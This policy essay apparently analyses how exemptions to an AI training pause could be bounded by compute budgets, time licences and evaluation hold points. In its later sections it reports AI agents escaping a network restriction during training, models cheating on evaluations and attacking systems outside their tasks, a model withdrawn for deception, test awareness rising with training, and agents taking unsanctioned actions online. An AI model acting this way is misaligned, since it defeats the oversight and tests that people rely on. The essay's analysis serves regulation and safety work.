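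A licence metered by operations would give each of the 25,000 chips 4×10²¹ FLOP, while one metered by running time would give each about 2,800 hours. Metering time is easier to build but less exact, because better software could raise the useful share of each chip's peak from 40% to 50%, and the same hours would then yield 1.25×10²⁶ FLOP in total. A time-metered licence would still improve on a calendar date if the clock stopped whenever the chip was off.

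Al Ramiah and colleagues think that developers could add such licences to existing chips through software updates after less than a year of research, but well-resourced users might tamper with them or forge renewals. A more secure design puts a supervising processor beside each chip in a tamper-proof enclosure. The processor issues a "receipt" for each intermediate result, so that an auditor can trace and add up the operations behind the final weights. Unlike a simple counter, this would distinguish training from other work. They expect the secure version to take several years, and warn that a developer could still divide a large run among chips that each stay within their limit. Until such hardware exists, an exemption would depend mostly on inspectors, logs and penalties for false reports.

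### When the same compute buys more

Even a perfectly measured budget can become too generous, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same compute. Effective compute adjusts for this. If algorithms improve by a factor *g* each year,

**effective compute = FLOP × *g*ᵗ**

where *t* is the number of years since the regulator approved the run. With threefold annual progress, a developer that waits a year and then spends its 10²⁶ FLOP gets what 3×10²⁶ would have bought at approval. The budget has no clock, so nothing in it prevents the delay. Algorithm research that stays outside the count would make waiting more attractive still, especially if the pause also holds back the developer's rivals.

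Scher and colleagues use the threefold figure, which comes from a 2024 study of language models by Anson Ho and others. But *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), also from MIRI, gives estimates from 3 to 60 times a year. The table shows how that range affects a fixed budget. The tenfold row is an illustrative middle case.

| Annual progress | Worth of 10²⁶ FLOP after six months | Worth after a year | Budget that would buy the original capability after a year | Time on the hypothetical cluster |
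|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 1.7×10²⁶ | 3×10²⁶ | 3.3×10²⁵ | 39 days |
| 10× | 3.2×10²⁶ | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 12 days |
| 60× | 7.7×10²⁶ | 6×10²⁷ | 1.7×10²⁴ | 2 days |

A regulator that wanted to keep the approved capability level constant for a year would have to choose between 39 days of training and two days. Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, as much as around two years of ordinary progress.

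The threshold has the same problem. At threefold progress, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take less than 10²⁵ in about 25 months, and a developer could then train it without an exemption. At the highest rate, that would happen in less than seven months. Barnett argues that governments would probably also have to restrict some AI research to restrain progress for more than a few months. The draft treaty restricts some research, so its fixed thresholds are more stable than they would be in a pause that covered only training.

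These calculations overstate what a developer can gain during an uninterrupted run. Threefold annual progress is a factor of about 1.4 over 116 days, but a developer usually chooses its methods at the start and can't apply every later discovery to a partly trained model. The objection is strongest when the run starts late, stops for months or leaves much of the budget for post-training.

### Post-training and computation in use

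Developers have shifted more of their effort to post-training, and to "reasoning" models that compute for longer before they answer. A budget that covers both pretraining and post-training can account for the shift to post-training. If a developer moves 3×10²⁵ of its 10²⁶ training FLOP from pretraining to reinforcement learning, its total stays the same.

However, total compute may no longer be a good guide to capability, because an operation used to improve a strong model could add more capability than one used early in pretraining. The regulator could divide the budget, allowing perhaps 8×10²⁵ FLOP for pretraining and 2×10²⁵ for post-training, with no transfers from the first to the second. This would prevent a developer from cutting pretraining to run a much larger round of reinforcement learning, but it would also lead to disputes about where one stage ends and the next begins.

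A training budget doesn't count the compute used to run the finished model. On day 117, the developer still has 25,000 chips and can let the model work on each problem for much longer than testers did. Barnett warns that governments may also have to monitor the use of models if longer computation can make them dangerous, though the necessary clusters might be large enough to be monitored already.

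Scher and Thiergart suggest a way to keep such a cluster usable while preventing large training runs. Chips in groups of, say, 128 would have fast connections to one another but very slow connections to anything outside the group. Each group could send out text, but not the much larger volumes of data that chips exchange when they train a model together. A regulator could impose this arrangement when the budget ran out. It would help prevent unauthorised training but would not limit how long the model could reason, so the exemption would need a separate condition on use.

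### Adjusting the budget

A regulator could respond to algorithmic progress by approving a training method along with the compute budget. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires monitored runs to use only techniques on an approved list, and its technical body approves possible small changes in advance. Under a similar exemption, a developer that started a year late would still have to use the method approved a year earlier, so its 10²⁶ FLOP would produce a model roughly as capable as the regulator expected. However, developers would also need approval for useful repairs and safety improvements, and the regulator would need staff who could recognise an important change in a large body of code.

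Alternatively, the budget could shrink on a schedule until training begins. It would have to fall by about 9% a month to offset threefold annual progress, so a developer that started six months late would receive 5.8×10²⁵ FLOP. Offsetting sixtyfold progress would require a monthly cut of 29%. Everyone could calculate the budget in advance, and the developer would have a reason to start promptly. But the schedule depends on a forecast, and the published estimates differ too much to show which rate is right.

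The regulator could also restate the budget in effective compute and measure progress as it happens. Suppose inspectors train two small models to the same test score, one with the method approved a year ago and one with the developer's current method. If the old method takes 3×10²² FLOP and the new one takes 10²² FLOP, the new method is three times as efficient. The hypothetical cluster could complete both runs in little more than an hour.

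Applying the result to a run 10,000 times larger is difficult. A threefold gain in the small models might be twofold or sixfold at full size, which would put the adjusted budget at 5×10²⁵ or 1.7×10²⁵ FLOP. The developer would also benefit from handing over a poor version of its new method, so inspectors would have to take the code from the actual run. Inspectors could probably detect a large improvement this way, but not measure it precisely enough to settle a dispute over a few weeks of training.

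Al Ramiah and colleagues propose something similar for thresholds, with an expert panel revising the limit when a model reaches a given score on a broad set of capability tests using less compute than earlier models needed. They consider tests useful for adjusting a compute limit, but don't want them to trigger a pause directly because they can miss unknown dangers. They don't specify which tests to use, and they recommend a substantial safety margin. The panel's revisions would come late, since it could respond only after someone had trained the more efficient model and disclosed its compute.

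Anthropic (2026) raised the same concern in its Advanced AI Framework, published in June. The company proposed rules for developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train and who either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A government agency would review these criteria at least annually. Anthropic wrote that it "may make sense" to introduce a capability threshold over time, because dangerous models may come to need less compute. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes this as a proposal to shift eventually to capability-based thresholds, which is firmer than Anthropic's wording.

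Anthropic's proposal concerns which developers the rules cover, so it doesn't settle how an exemption should end. An annual review would still be too slow for a compute budget at the upper end of Barnett's range, where by the next review the same FLOP could do what took 60 times as much at the previous one. If the regulator has to test other models to find out how capable a model a budget can produce, it has good reason to test the exempted model as well.

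## Exemptions that stop at capability evaluations until approval is renewed

A checkpoint-based exemption lets a developer train only as far as the next evaluation, and any further training needs a new approval. For the hypothetical run, the first permission might cover 1.6×10²⁵ FLOP, which the cluster reaches on about day 19. The regulator would make no commitment to approve the remaining 84% of the run's compute.

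A checkpoint-based exemption lets the regulator use test results to approve the run one stretch at a time. With a date or a compute budget, the regulator has to decide how far the run may go before anyone has seen the model. The drawback of checkpoints is that the developer has to start spending without knowing whether it may finish the run, which would cost about $139 million in total at an assumed $2 per chip-hour.

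### Reports, objection rules and hold points

Many rules require developers to test models during training, but few end a developer's permission to train. Suppose testers find on day 74 that a partly trained model could help a novice make a biological weapon.

If the law requires only a report, the developer sends in the result and continues the run. The regulator may have a general power to revoke the exemption, but unless it uses that power, the run finishes on day 116. California's Senate Bill 53 contains a reporting duty of this sort and doesn't require developers to wait for a reply. Large developers must send a state office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

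The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, raises the same problem with Amodei's call for compulsory testing and auditing. The major developers already test their models before release, but running the tests doesn't by itself give them any "teeth". Amodei would also let authorities block training that poses an unacceptable risk, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). That partly answers the objection, though the authorities would still have to use that power.

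Under an objection rule with a 14-day window, the developer keeps training the model while the regulator reviews the results. If the regulator objects on day 85, training has already used 7.3×10²⁵ FLOP instead of 6.4×10²⁵. If the regulator misses the deadline on day 88, the run continues to the end. A stricter version would pause training during the window, but training would still resume if the regulator didn't object in time.

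With a hold point, training stops on day 74 until the regulator approves more. The exemption runs out only under this rule. Under the others, the developer has permission for the whole run from day 1, and the regulator has to revoke it to stop training.

### One evaluation, step by step

On day 74 the developer stops training and saves a snapshot. Inspectors record a digital fingerprint of the file so they can later confirm that training resumed from the weights the testers examined.

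The testers then try to draw out everything the model can do, which is called elicitation. A snapshot from the middle of pretraining continues text but follows instructions badly, so it could fail a test on a subject it knows well. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's safety policy, which *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes, required at least basic fine-tuning so that the model follows instructions, uses tools and refuses less often. Testers also add software that lets the model plan, run code and correct its mistakes. OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because people keep finding better techniques.

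A hold point forbids training, but testers need to train the model a little to elicit its capabilities properly. The law should therefore let them fine-tune a copy within a compute limit, and forbid the developer from putting the copy's weights back into the training run.

Next, the regulator compares the results with limits it set before the run, so that neither side can move them after seeing the scores. Developers usually describe their limits in words. One of Anthropic's thresholds in version 2.2 was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A regulator would have to decide in advance which test results meet such a description.

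The limit for approval also has to be lower than the level that the regulator considers dangerous. An approval on day 74 covers every version of the model up to the next evaluation, and the later versions will be more capable than the snapshot. So

**highest score that allows approval = dangerous score − largest gain expected before the next evaluation**

If 60 out of 100 on a biology test marks the dangerous level, and a model could gain 12 points before the next evaluation, the regulator should refuse to renew approval for any model that scores above 48. The margin should be wider if the test is unreliable. A developer near the limit might ask for more frequent evaluations, because its model would be expected to gain less between them and the regulator could allow a higher score.

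To estimate the gain, the regulator needs the developer's forecasts. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) suggests that before a run starts, developers disclose its expected dates, compute and capability level, and how they will monitor it. These figures should be consistent with each other. A regulator could also ask for a predicted score at every evaluation. If a model passes with a score of 45 when the developer predicted 30, the regulator should put much less trust in the developer's forecast for the next stretch of training.

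The regulator then reviews the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next stretch of training is acceptably safe. Here it would have to cover the training from 6.4×10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP and explain how the developer will contain the model, monitor its behaviour and protect its weights from theft. AI Futures Project proposes that outside assessors with employee-level access estimate the risk from a company's operations over a specific future period. The government would average their estimates and compare the average with a ceiling, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month.

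The group admits that 1% is enormously high. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. Assessors may also be unable to estimate the risk as precisely as the figure implies, because there is no record of AI catastrophes to check their estimates against. But an estimate for a set future period suits a hold point, since the approval covers a set stretch of training.

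Finally, the regulator approves the next stretch of training, approves it with conditions, or refuses. It might let training continue only on a cluster without internet access, or order another stop at 8×10²⁵ FLOP. After a refusal, the developer keeps the snapshot and can apply again once it has better safeguards. But if its researchers may freely use the model that failed the test inside the company until then, the refusal prevents only the last 36% of the planned training.

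### If the regulator is late

A hold point delays the developer when the regulator is slow. Even a well-staffed agency could fall behind if several developers reached an evaluation in the same week. The law could let training resume if no decision arrives within 21 days, but the agency would then have to object in time to keep training paused, and a developer could gain by sending it more documents than it could review by the deadline.

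With an open-ended hold, an agency could block a company permanently by never deciding. AI Futures Project warns that a malicious government could abuse rules based on safety cases more easily than compute limits, which apply equally to every leading developer. The group also expects companies to press assessors to find their models safe, and thinks it is difficult to build an institution that can resist this pressure.

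The law can keep training stopped until approval is renewed and still discourage the government from delaying. After 21 days, the application could pass to an independent panel with ten days to decide, and the government could start paying for the idle chips, which would cost $1.2 million a day at the assumed price. A court could also order the agency to decide without ordering it to approve.

Early notice would make such delays rarer. If developers announce their training dates, as Belfield recommends, public testing institutes can have staff ready. Belfield also wants developers to say beforehand who the evaluators will be and how many weeks they will have.

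### When the next evaluation falls due

The word "checkpoint" doesn't specify when the evaluation happens. The law still has to set a trigger, which can be based on days elapsed, compute used or some measure of the model's capability.

The table applies four schedules to the hypothetical run. It counts only days of training and assumes that each evaluation stops the run for a week.

| Evaluations due | Training days on which they fall | Longest gap between evaluations | Last evaluation to end of run | Delay from week-long holds |
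|---|---|---|---|---|
| At each quadrupling from 10²⁴ FLOP | 5, 19, 74 | 56 days | 42 days | 21 days |
| At each doubling from 10²⁴ FLOP | 2, 5, 9, 19, 37, 74 | 37 days | 42 days | 42 days |
| At each doubling from 10²⁵ FLOP | 12, 23, 46, 93 | 46 days | 23 days | 28 days |
| Every 30 days | 30, 60, 90 | 30 days | 26 days | 21 days |

Spacing evaluations by multiples of compute makes sense because capability doesn't rise at a steady rate over time. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* notes, in a comparison of American and Chinese developers, that each further gain takes multiplicatively more compute. Compute doubles between days 30 and 60 of the run, but grows by only half between days 60 and 90. Monthly evaluations therefore start late, after the run has already passed 2.5×10²⁵ FLOP, and then become more frequent relative to the model's likely progress. A regulator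 may want more frequent evaluations near the end, when the model is most capable.

The starting point matters as much as the multiple. Moving from quadruplings to doublings of 10²⁴ FLOP adds three evaluations, for a total of six, but none falls after day 74. Three of the six fall before the run reaches 10²⁵ FLOP, when the developer doesn't yet need an exemption because the Sanders–Casar pause would reportedly begin at that threshold. Counting doublings from 10²⁵ instead requires two fewer evaluations and puts the last one at day 93. Early tests are still somewhat useful as rehearsals, and the testers could run them on a snapshot of the model while training continues.

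All these schedules also need evaluations at the end of pretraining and at the end of the whole run, because a developer could greatly improve a model in post-training without reaching the next doubling.

An exemption that ends at a given capability level would deal with this directly, but someone has to keep measuring the model to know when it reaches that level. The usual solution is to run cheap automated tests often and a full evaluation when the scores reach a set threshold. Magic, a company that builds coding models, promised to introduce a full set of dangerous-capability tests once its models passed 50% on a public coding benchmark, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

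OpenAI proposed another measure on 30 November 2026. It would combine other evaluations with perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text:

**perplexity = 1 ÷ average probability the model gave to the text that actually came next**

A model that gives the right next token a 25% chance on average, using the geometric mean, has a perplexity of 4, and a better model has a lower perplexity. Perplexity takes little compute to measure throughout pretraining, so a regulator could require a full evaluation each time it fell by a set amount.

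However, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI's published values also come from its own internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. A regulator could solve the comparison and checking problems by measuring every model itself on the same unpublished text. Those measurements would still miss gains from step-by-step reasoning, and during post-training the regulator would also need a limit in compute or days.

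### What a hold costs

A seven-day hold on 25,000 chips takes 4.2 million chip-hours away from training. At $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $8.4 million, or 6% of the cost of the run. At $4, it would be $16.8 million. These figures assume that the chips sit idle, which is unlikely because the evaluation needs some of them and the developer could use the rest to serve customers with its existing models.

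A developer could also use its chips in ways that weaken the hold. AI Futures Project sees a risk that companies would stockpile training data for later if a pause only allowed them to run models for customers. A developer could do the same while it waits for a decision. In a week, it could also use about 6×10²⁴ FLOP to train a separate model without reaching the Sanders–Casar threshold. The exemption should list what the developer may use the chips for during a hold.

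Lost time probably matters more to developers than idle chips. Week-long holds at every doubling from 10²⁴ FLOP would add six weeks to the run, the same as the minimum delay Anthropic announced for its next model. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called a delay of that length "very substantial". Under a pause, American rivals would also need exemptions and face the same holds, so a developer would mainly fall behind companies in countries outside the pause.

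### Intervals that developers have set

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind used multiples of effective compute in earlier versions of their safety policies. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic ran preliminary tests to see whether a model was notably more capable than the last one it had fully assessed. A model counted as notably more capable if it had a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements. Anthropic used months for the second criterion because it had no good way to measure those improvements, according to the policy text in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

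Suppose that a year ago the developer in the hypothetical run fully assessed a model trained with 5×10²⁵ FLOP. Four times that is 2×10²⁶ FLOP, twice the size of the new run, so a rule based on raw compute would not require an assessment during the run. If the rule also counts algorithmic progress, and algorithms have improved threefold since then, the new model reaches the fourfold mark at 6.7×10²⁵ FLOP, on day 77. Whether the test happened would therefore depend on the developer's own estimate of algorithmic progress. The six-month limit wouldn't trigger a test either, because the run takes less than four months.

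The later versions of OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's policies, quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, rely more on judgement. Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model for its first external deployment, then again if it gains meaningful new capabilities. Version 2 of OpenAI's policy covers models with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold. If OpenAI's forecasts suggest severe risk before release, the company also picks a suitable point during development for the policy to cover. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards during development only for models with "Critical" capability, the higher of its two levels. For "High" capability, the safeguards must be ready by deployment.

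Other companies kept fixed intervals. Naver, a South Korean internet company, aims to evaluate its systems every quarter, or sooner if performance has risen sixfold. Microsoft runs an initial assessment during pretraining, after pretraining, and before deployment, then repeats it at least every six months to catch gains from post-training.

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced version 2.2 with version 3.0, which relies on published risk reports and safety roadmaps. The new version dropped the company's earlier pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. A developer can remove a hold point from its own policy when holding becomes expensive, which is a strong argument for putting hold points in law.

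The European Union's Code of Practice, which developers can sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act, is broader. Signatories carry out light evaluations throughout a model's life at trigger points, which they may define by time, training compute, stage of development, computation used when the model runs, or what users or the model can access. Poor results lead to a deeper assessment. Signatories also promise to continue development only if they judge the risks acceptable. This amounts to a duty to stop, but the developer chooses the trigger points, judges the results, and can resume without anyone's approval.

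### Safety cases for training

OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. In September, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of guidelines that apply only to reinforcement learning. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* reports that they include blocking thresholds linked to whether a model recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI also recommends a live monitor that alerts a member of staff and automatically pauses a run before it causes harm.

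Unlike a schedule, an automatic pause can stop a run on the day something goes wrong. Under OpenAI's guidelines, the company decides whether to restart the run, but a regulator could adopt the same automatic pause and require its own approval before training resumes. OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and accepts that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that developers did not foresee.

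By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and was asking for stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model must now pass one safety review to move from research to use by employees, and another before outside users get access. All training belongs to the research stage, so the hypothetical run could start and finish without either review.

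### Amodei's case for capability thresholds

Amodei's fifth principle for legislation is about the pace of development. A law could limit the compute companies spend on making models more capable, or it could forbid them to train and deploy models above certain capability levels without matching safety measures. Amodei prefers the capability rule and wants a qualified agency to set the levels, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Diario TI reports that he does not propose specific levels.

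The preference for capability thresholds fits the concern Anthropic raised in June that dangerous models may come to need less compute. A capability threshold would catch a developer that found a way to build a dangerous model with little compute, while a developer with strong safeguards could keep training. But a capability threshold works only once somebody has built and tested the model, whereas a compute cap applies before a run begins. Until an agency sets the values, nobody can tell how strict the rule would be.

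As press accounts describe it, the proposal also lacks a hold point. Mynavi News writes that authorities could block training or deployment when a model at a given capability level doesn't meet the safety standards for that level. If the authorities have to act to stop a run, the rule works like revocation, and the run would continue if the agency were distracted. A legislature could fix this by forbidding training past each threshold until the agency approves it.

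OpenAI's proposal, published a few hours after Amodei's, is closer to a hold point. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, and the first threshold would test whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). But OpenAI doesn't explain how anyone would enforce the limits or what role governments would have. Without an outside body to judge the demonstration, each developer would decide for itself whether its safeguards were sufficient.

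### American release approvals in 2026

In 2026, the US government held back AI models only after developers had trained them. In his executive order of 2 June, President Trump disclaimed any mandatory licensing of new models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them. On 26 June, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

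The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes these events and argues that the programme is voluntary in name only. In August the administration reportedly finished a framework for such models but did not publish it. Developers therefore cannot know what result would satisfy the government, whereas at a hold point the regulator should set the limits in advance.

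For GPT-5.6, the arrangement worked much like a hold point on release, and OpenAI waited 12 days for clearance. But it had the finished model throughout, and none of the reported measures stopped it from starting another training run. ChinaTalk argues more generally that holding models back before release doesn't slow the growth of their capabilities.

OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and exceeded the limits of its tasks. According to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the company still hopes to put the same base model through more reinforcement learning and build later GPT-6 models from it. If a regulator with power only over releases had blocked the release, this further training would still have been lawful. Under a checkpoint-based exemption that covered post-training, OpenAI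 would have needed a new approval first.

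## Whether capability evaluations can support a decision to continue

A hold point makes further training depend on test results, so it is only as good as the tests. The argument for letting a run continue after a good result rests on these premises:

- If the model has a dangerous capability, the tests will reveal it.
- Testers can finish their work during the hold.
- Other competent testers would get much the same score, so a legal limit has a clear meaning.
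- Nothing decisive happens before the next evaluation.

Approving more training takes stronger evidence than refusing it, because a low score may show only that the testers set the model up badly, stopped it too soon or chose the wrong task.

### Abilities that tests can miss

Testers usually cap the number of tokens a model may use on each task. Their results can depend on that cap, according to *More compute, more capability*, an analysis by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI gave models computer-security tasks and estimated the longest task each could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the latest models, the estimate was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. If the law set its limit at 8 hours, the regulator would approve more training if testers used the smaller cap and refuse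 it if they used the larger one.

Longer tasks take more tokens, so a low token cap cuts off the longest tasks first, which may be the ones that worry a regulator most. One of AISI's simulated cyberattacks would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. Newer models also gained more from extra tokens than older ones did, so last year's cap may be too low for this year's model. But on a set of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work.

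Tests also favour work that software can mark. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a November update from METR, reports that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. METR added longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both results suggest that AI still lacks some of the judgement research needs, but METR needed people to assess the evaluations. A regulator that relied on automatic marking could miss the point at which models acquired that judgement.

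A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, reported that awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. This was only one run, and a model can recognise a test without behaving differently. But if awareness generally grows with training, a good result on day 93 of the hypothetical run is weaker evidence than the same result on day 19, even though the later model is more capable.

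### Tests that outlast the run

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether AI helps novices with dangerous laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). The participants worked without instruction on tasks that model the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group, a difference that chance could easily explain.

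The laboratory work lasted from 26 June to 22 August 2025, and the results came out on 18 February 2026. If the hypothetical run had begun on the same day as the trial, it would have finished around 20 October, four months before publication. A regulator could ask for the results early, but pausing the run for the laboratory work alone would still take 58 days. At the assumed $2 per chip-hour, the idle chips would cost about $70 million, half the cost of the run. OpenAI and Anthropic also released new models during the trial, and the AI group could use them, so the results don't describe any single model.

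The trial was also too small to rule out a worrying effect, because so few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of success, their trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. When they pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A larger trial would give a clearer answer but would need more people and laboratory space.

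Hong and colleagues conclude that strong scores on biology benchmarks may overstate how much a model helps in practice. Human trials may therefore be most useful for calibrating faster tests. A regulator could run a trial on a finished model to learn how benchmark scores relate to practical help in the laboratory, then use the results to interpret a snapshot's scores.

Studies of a developer's internal work can also take too long to complete during a hold. METR spent 11 weeks investigating how Anthropic uses AI in its own research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, and probably finished at least one of them during METR's investigation.

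Even automated tests can be slow when the tasks are long. AISI estimates that an AI agent uses billions of tokens to do work that takes a person a week. At an assumed 100 tokens a second, a model would use about 60 million tokens on a single attempt in a seven-day hold. A billion tokens would take 10⁷ seconds, as long as the whole hypothetical run. Real attempts should go faster, since token counts often include text that the model only reads, and testers can run many tasks at once. But testers cannot speed up a long task much if each step depends on the one before.

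Testers then have to check how the model got its answers. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model in the analysis sometimes tried to cheat, for example by searching the internet for solutions or attacking systems outside the task. The Decoder gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4.

Asking the models whether they had cheated didn't reliably reveal it, so people have to read the records of the models' actions. If each record took half an hour, reading 475 of them would take one reviewer about six weeks. AISI also uses an AI monitor to search for cheating, but it can miss cases. AISI warns that pressure to work quickly could leave outside evaluators without enough time for these checks.

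### One model, several scores

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes in half its attempts. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. The result depended heavily on how METR treated the attempts that involved cheating.

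| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | none given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Under a legal limit of 50 hours, the regulator would approve more training if cheating counted as failure but refuse it under either of the other treatments.

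The law could specify in advance how to score cheating, and METR's standard method is to count it as failure. This makes sense for measuring honest work, but at a hold point, a model that cheats on tasks it could have solved gets a lower score and is therefore more likely to be approved. For a regulator worried about hacking, breaking into a test's hidden files is also evidence of a relevant skill. The safest rule would be to send any result with a lot of cheating to human reviewers and keep training on hold until they finish.

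Further benchmark scores that OpenAI shared, together with the long-term trend, led METR to believe that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. That is a reasonable expert judgement, but a developer could challenge it more easily than a score clearly over a limit.

The software around a model can change its score just as much. ARC-AGI-3 uses unfamiliar puzzle games to measure general problem-solving, not danger. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model's best score was 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with another. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The other setup also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

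If the legal limit were 80%, GPT-6 Astra would be under it with the standard setup and over it with the other on the same day. Averaging more results from each setup wouldn't resolve this, because at all six levels of reasoning effort that ARC Prize tried, the model scored below 80% with the standard setup and above 96% with the other. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company had already seen a similar effect in July, when it turned on the same kinds of features for GPT-5.6 Sol.

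ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score because the standard setup allows a fair comparison between developers, while the other measures what a model can do with features its developer built for it. A regulator at a hold point needs the highest score that any realistic setup can produce. The developer probably knows how to get that score but has little reason to disclose this, so the law should require it to hand over every setup it uses internally.

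A safety margin can absorb some of this variation, but the earlier biology example allowed only 12 points for improvement before the next evaluation, and the two ARC-AGI-3 setups differ by 37. A cautious regulator could use the top of METR's confidence interval instead of the central estimate. With the cheating attempts discarded, the top is 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. Almost any model with such an uncertain result would fail. That may be the right outcome, but the regulator would be refusing permission to continue because it couldn't measure the model's capabilities, not because it had found a danger.

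The unit of measurement also affects how much protection a limit gives. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's measure using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Moving from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was much easier for AI than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A rule that set the limit at a tenth of the dangerous level would therefore give less protection if that level were at the short end of the scale.

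Margins are also harder to justify if tests already exaggerate what AI can do. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that they do, using data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. From June to October, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's AI could complete with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Naam attributes the gap partly to benchmarks made of tidy tasks with clear right answers.

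If Naam is right, strict limits would stop some runs that pose little danger. But data from everyday work show only what a model usually achieves, and a regulator also has to consider what a determined user could get from it.

### Trouble between evaluations

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to work offline got around a network restriction during training and reached a public chatbot, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. A monitoring system alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. The hypothetical cluster performs about 9×10²² FLOP in that time, less than a thousandth of its run's total. Evaluations held weeks apart would be very unlikely to catch such an event in progress.

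Continuous monitoring can reduce this gap. The automatic pause that OpenAI recommends in its September guidelines would have stopped the run at the alert instead of hours later. The regulator could also require an unscheduled hold after any serious incident.

Tests can themselves cause incidents. From 25 to 28 July, AISI made 122 test runs on two security challenges and found 19 cases in which AI agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet, according to a technical paper that Willison quotes. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 created an account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and contacted the maintainer of a real project as part of an attempted attack. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no real-world harm.

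AISI had deliberately provided internet access and turned off the developers' cyber filters to see what the models could do. Any regulator that orders dangerous-capability tests faces a difficult trade-off, because an isolated network is safer but can hide abilities that depend on the internet. An evaluation during a hold would need its own containment plan, and a partly trained model may need a stricter one because nobody has much experience of how it behaves.

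### Checks that fail together

Because any one test can fail, a regulator will want several. Suppose each check misses a dangerous model 20% of the time. If the misses are independent, the chance that three checks all miss it is

**0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%**

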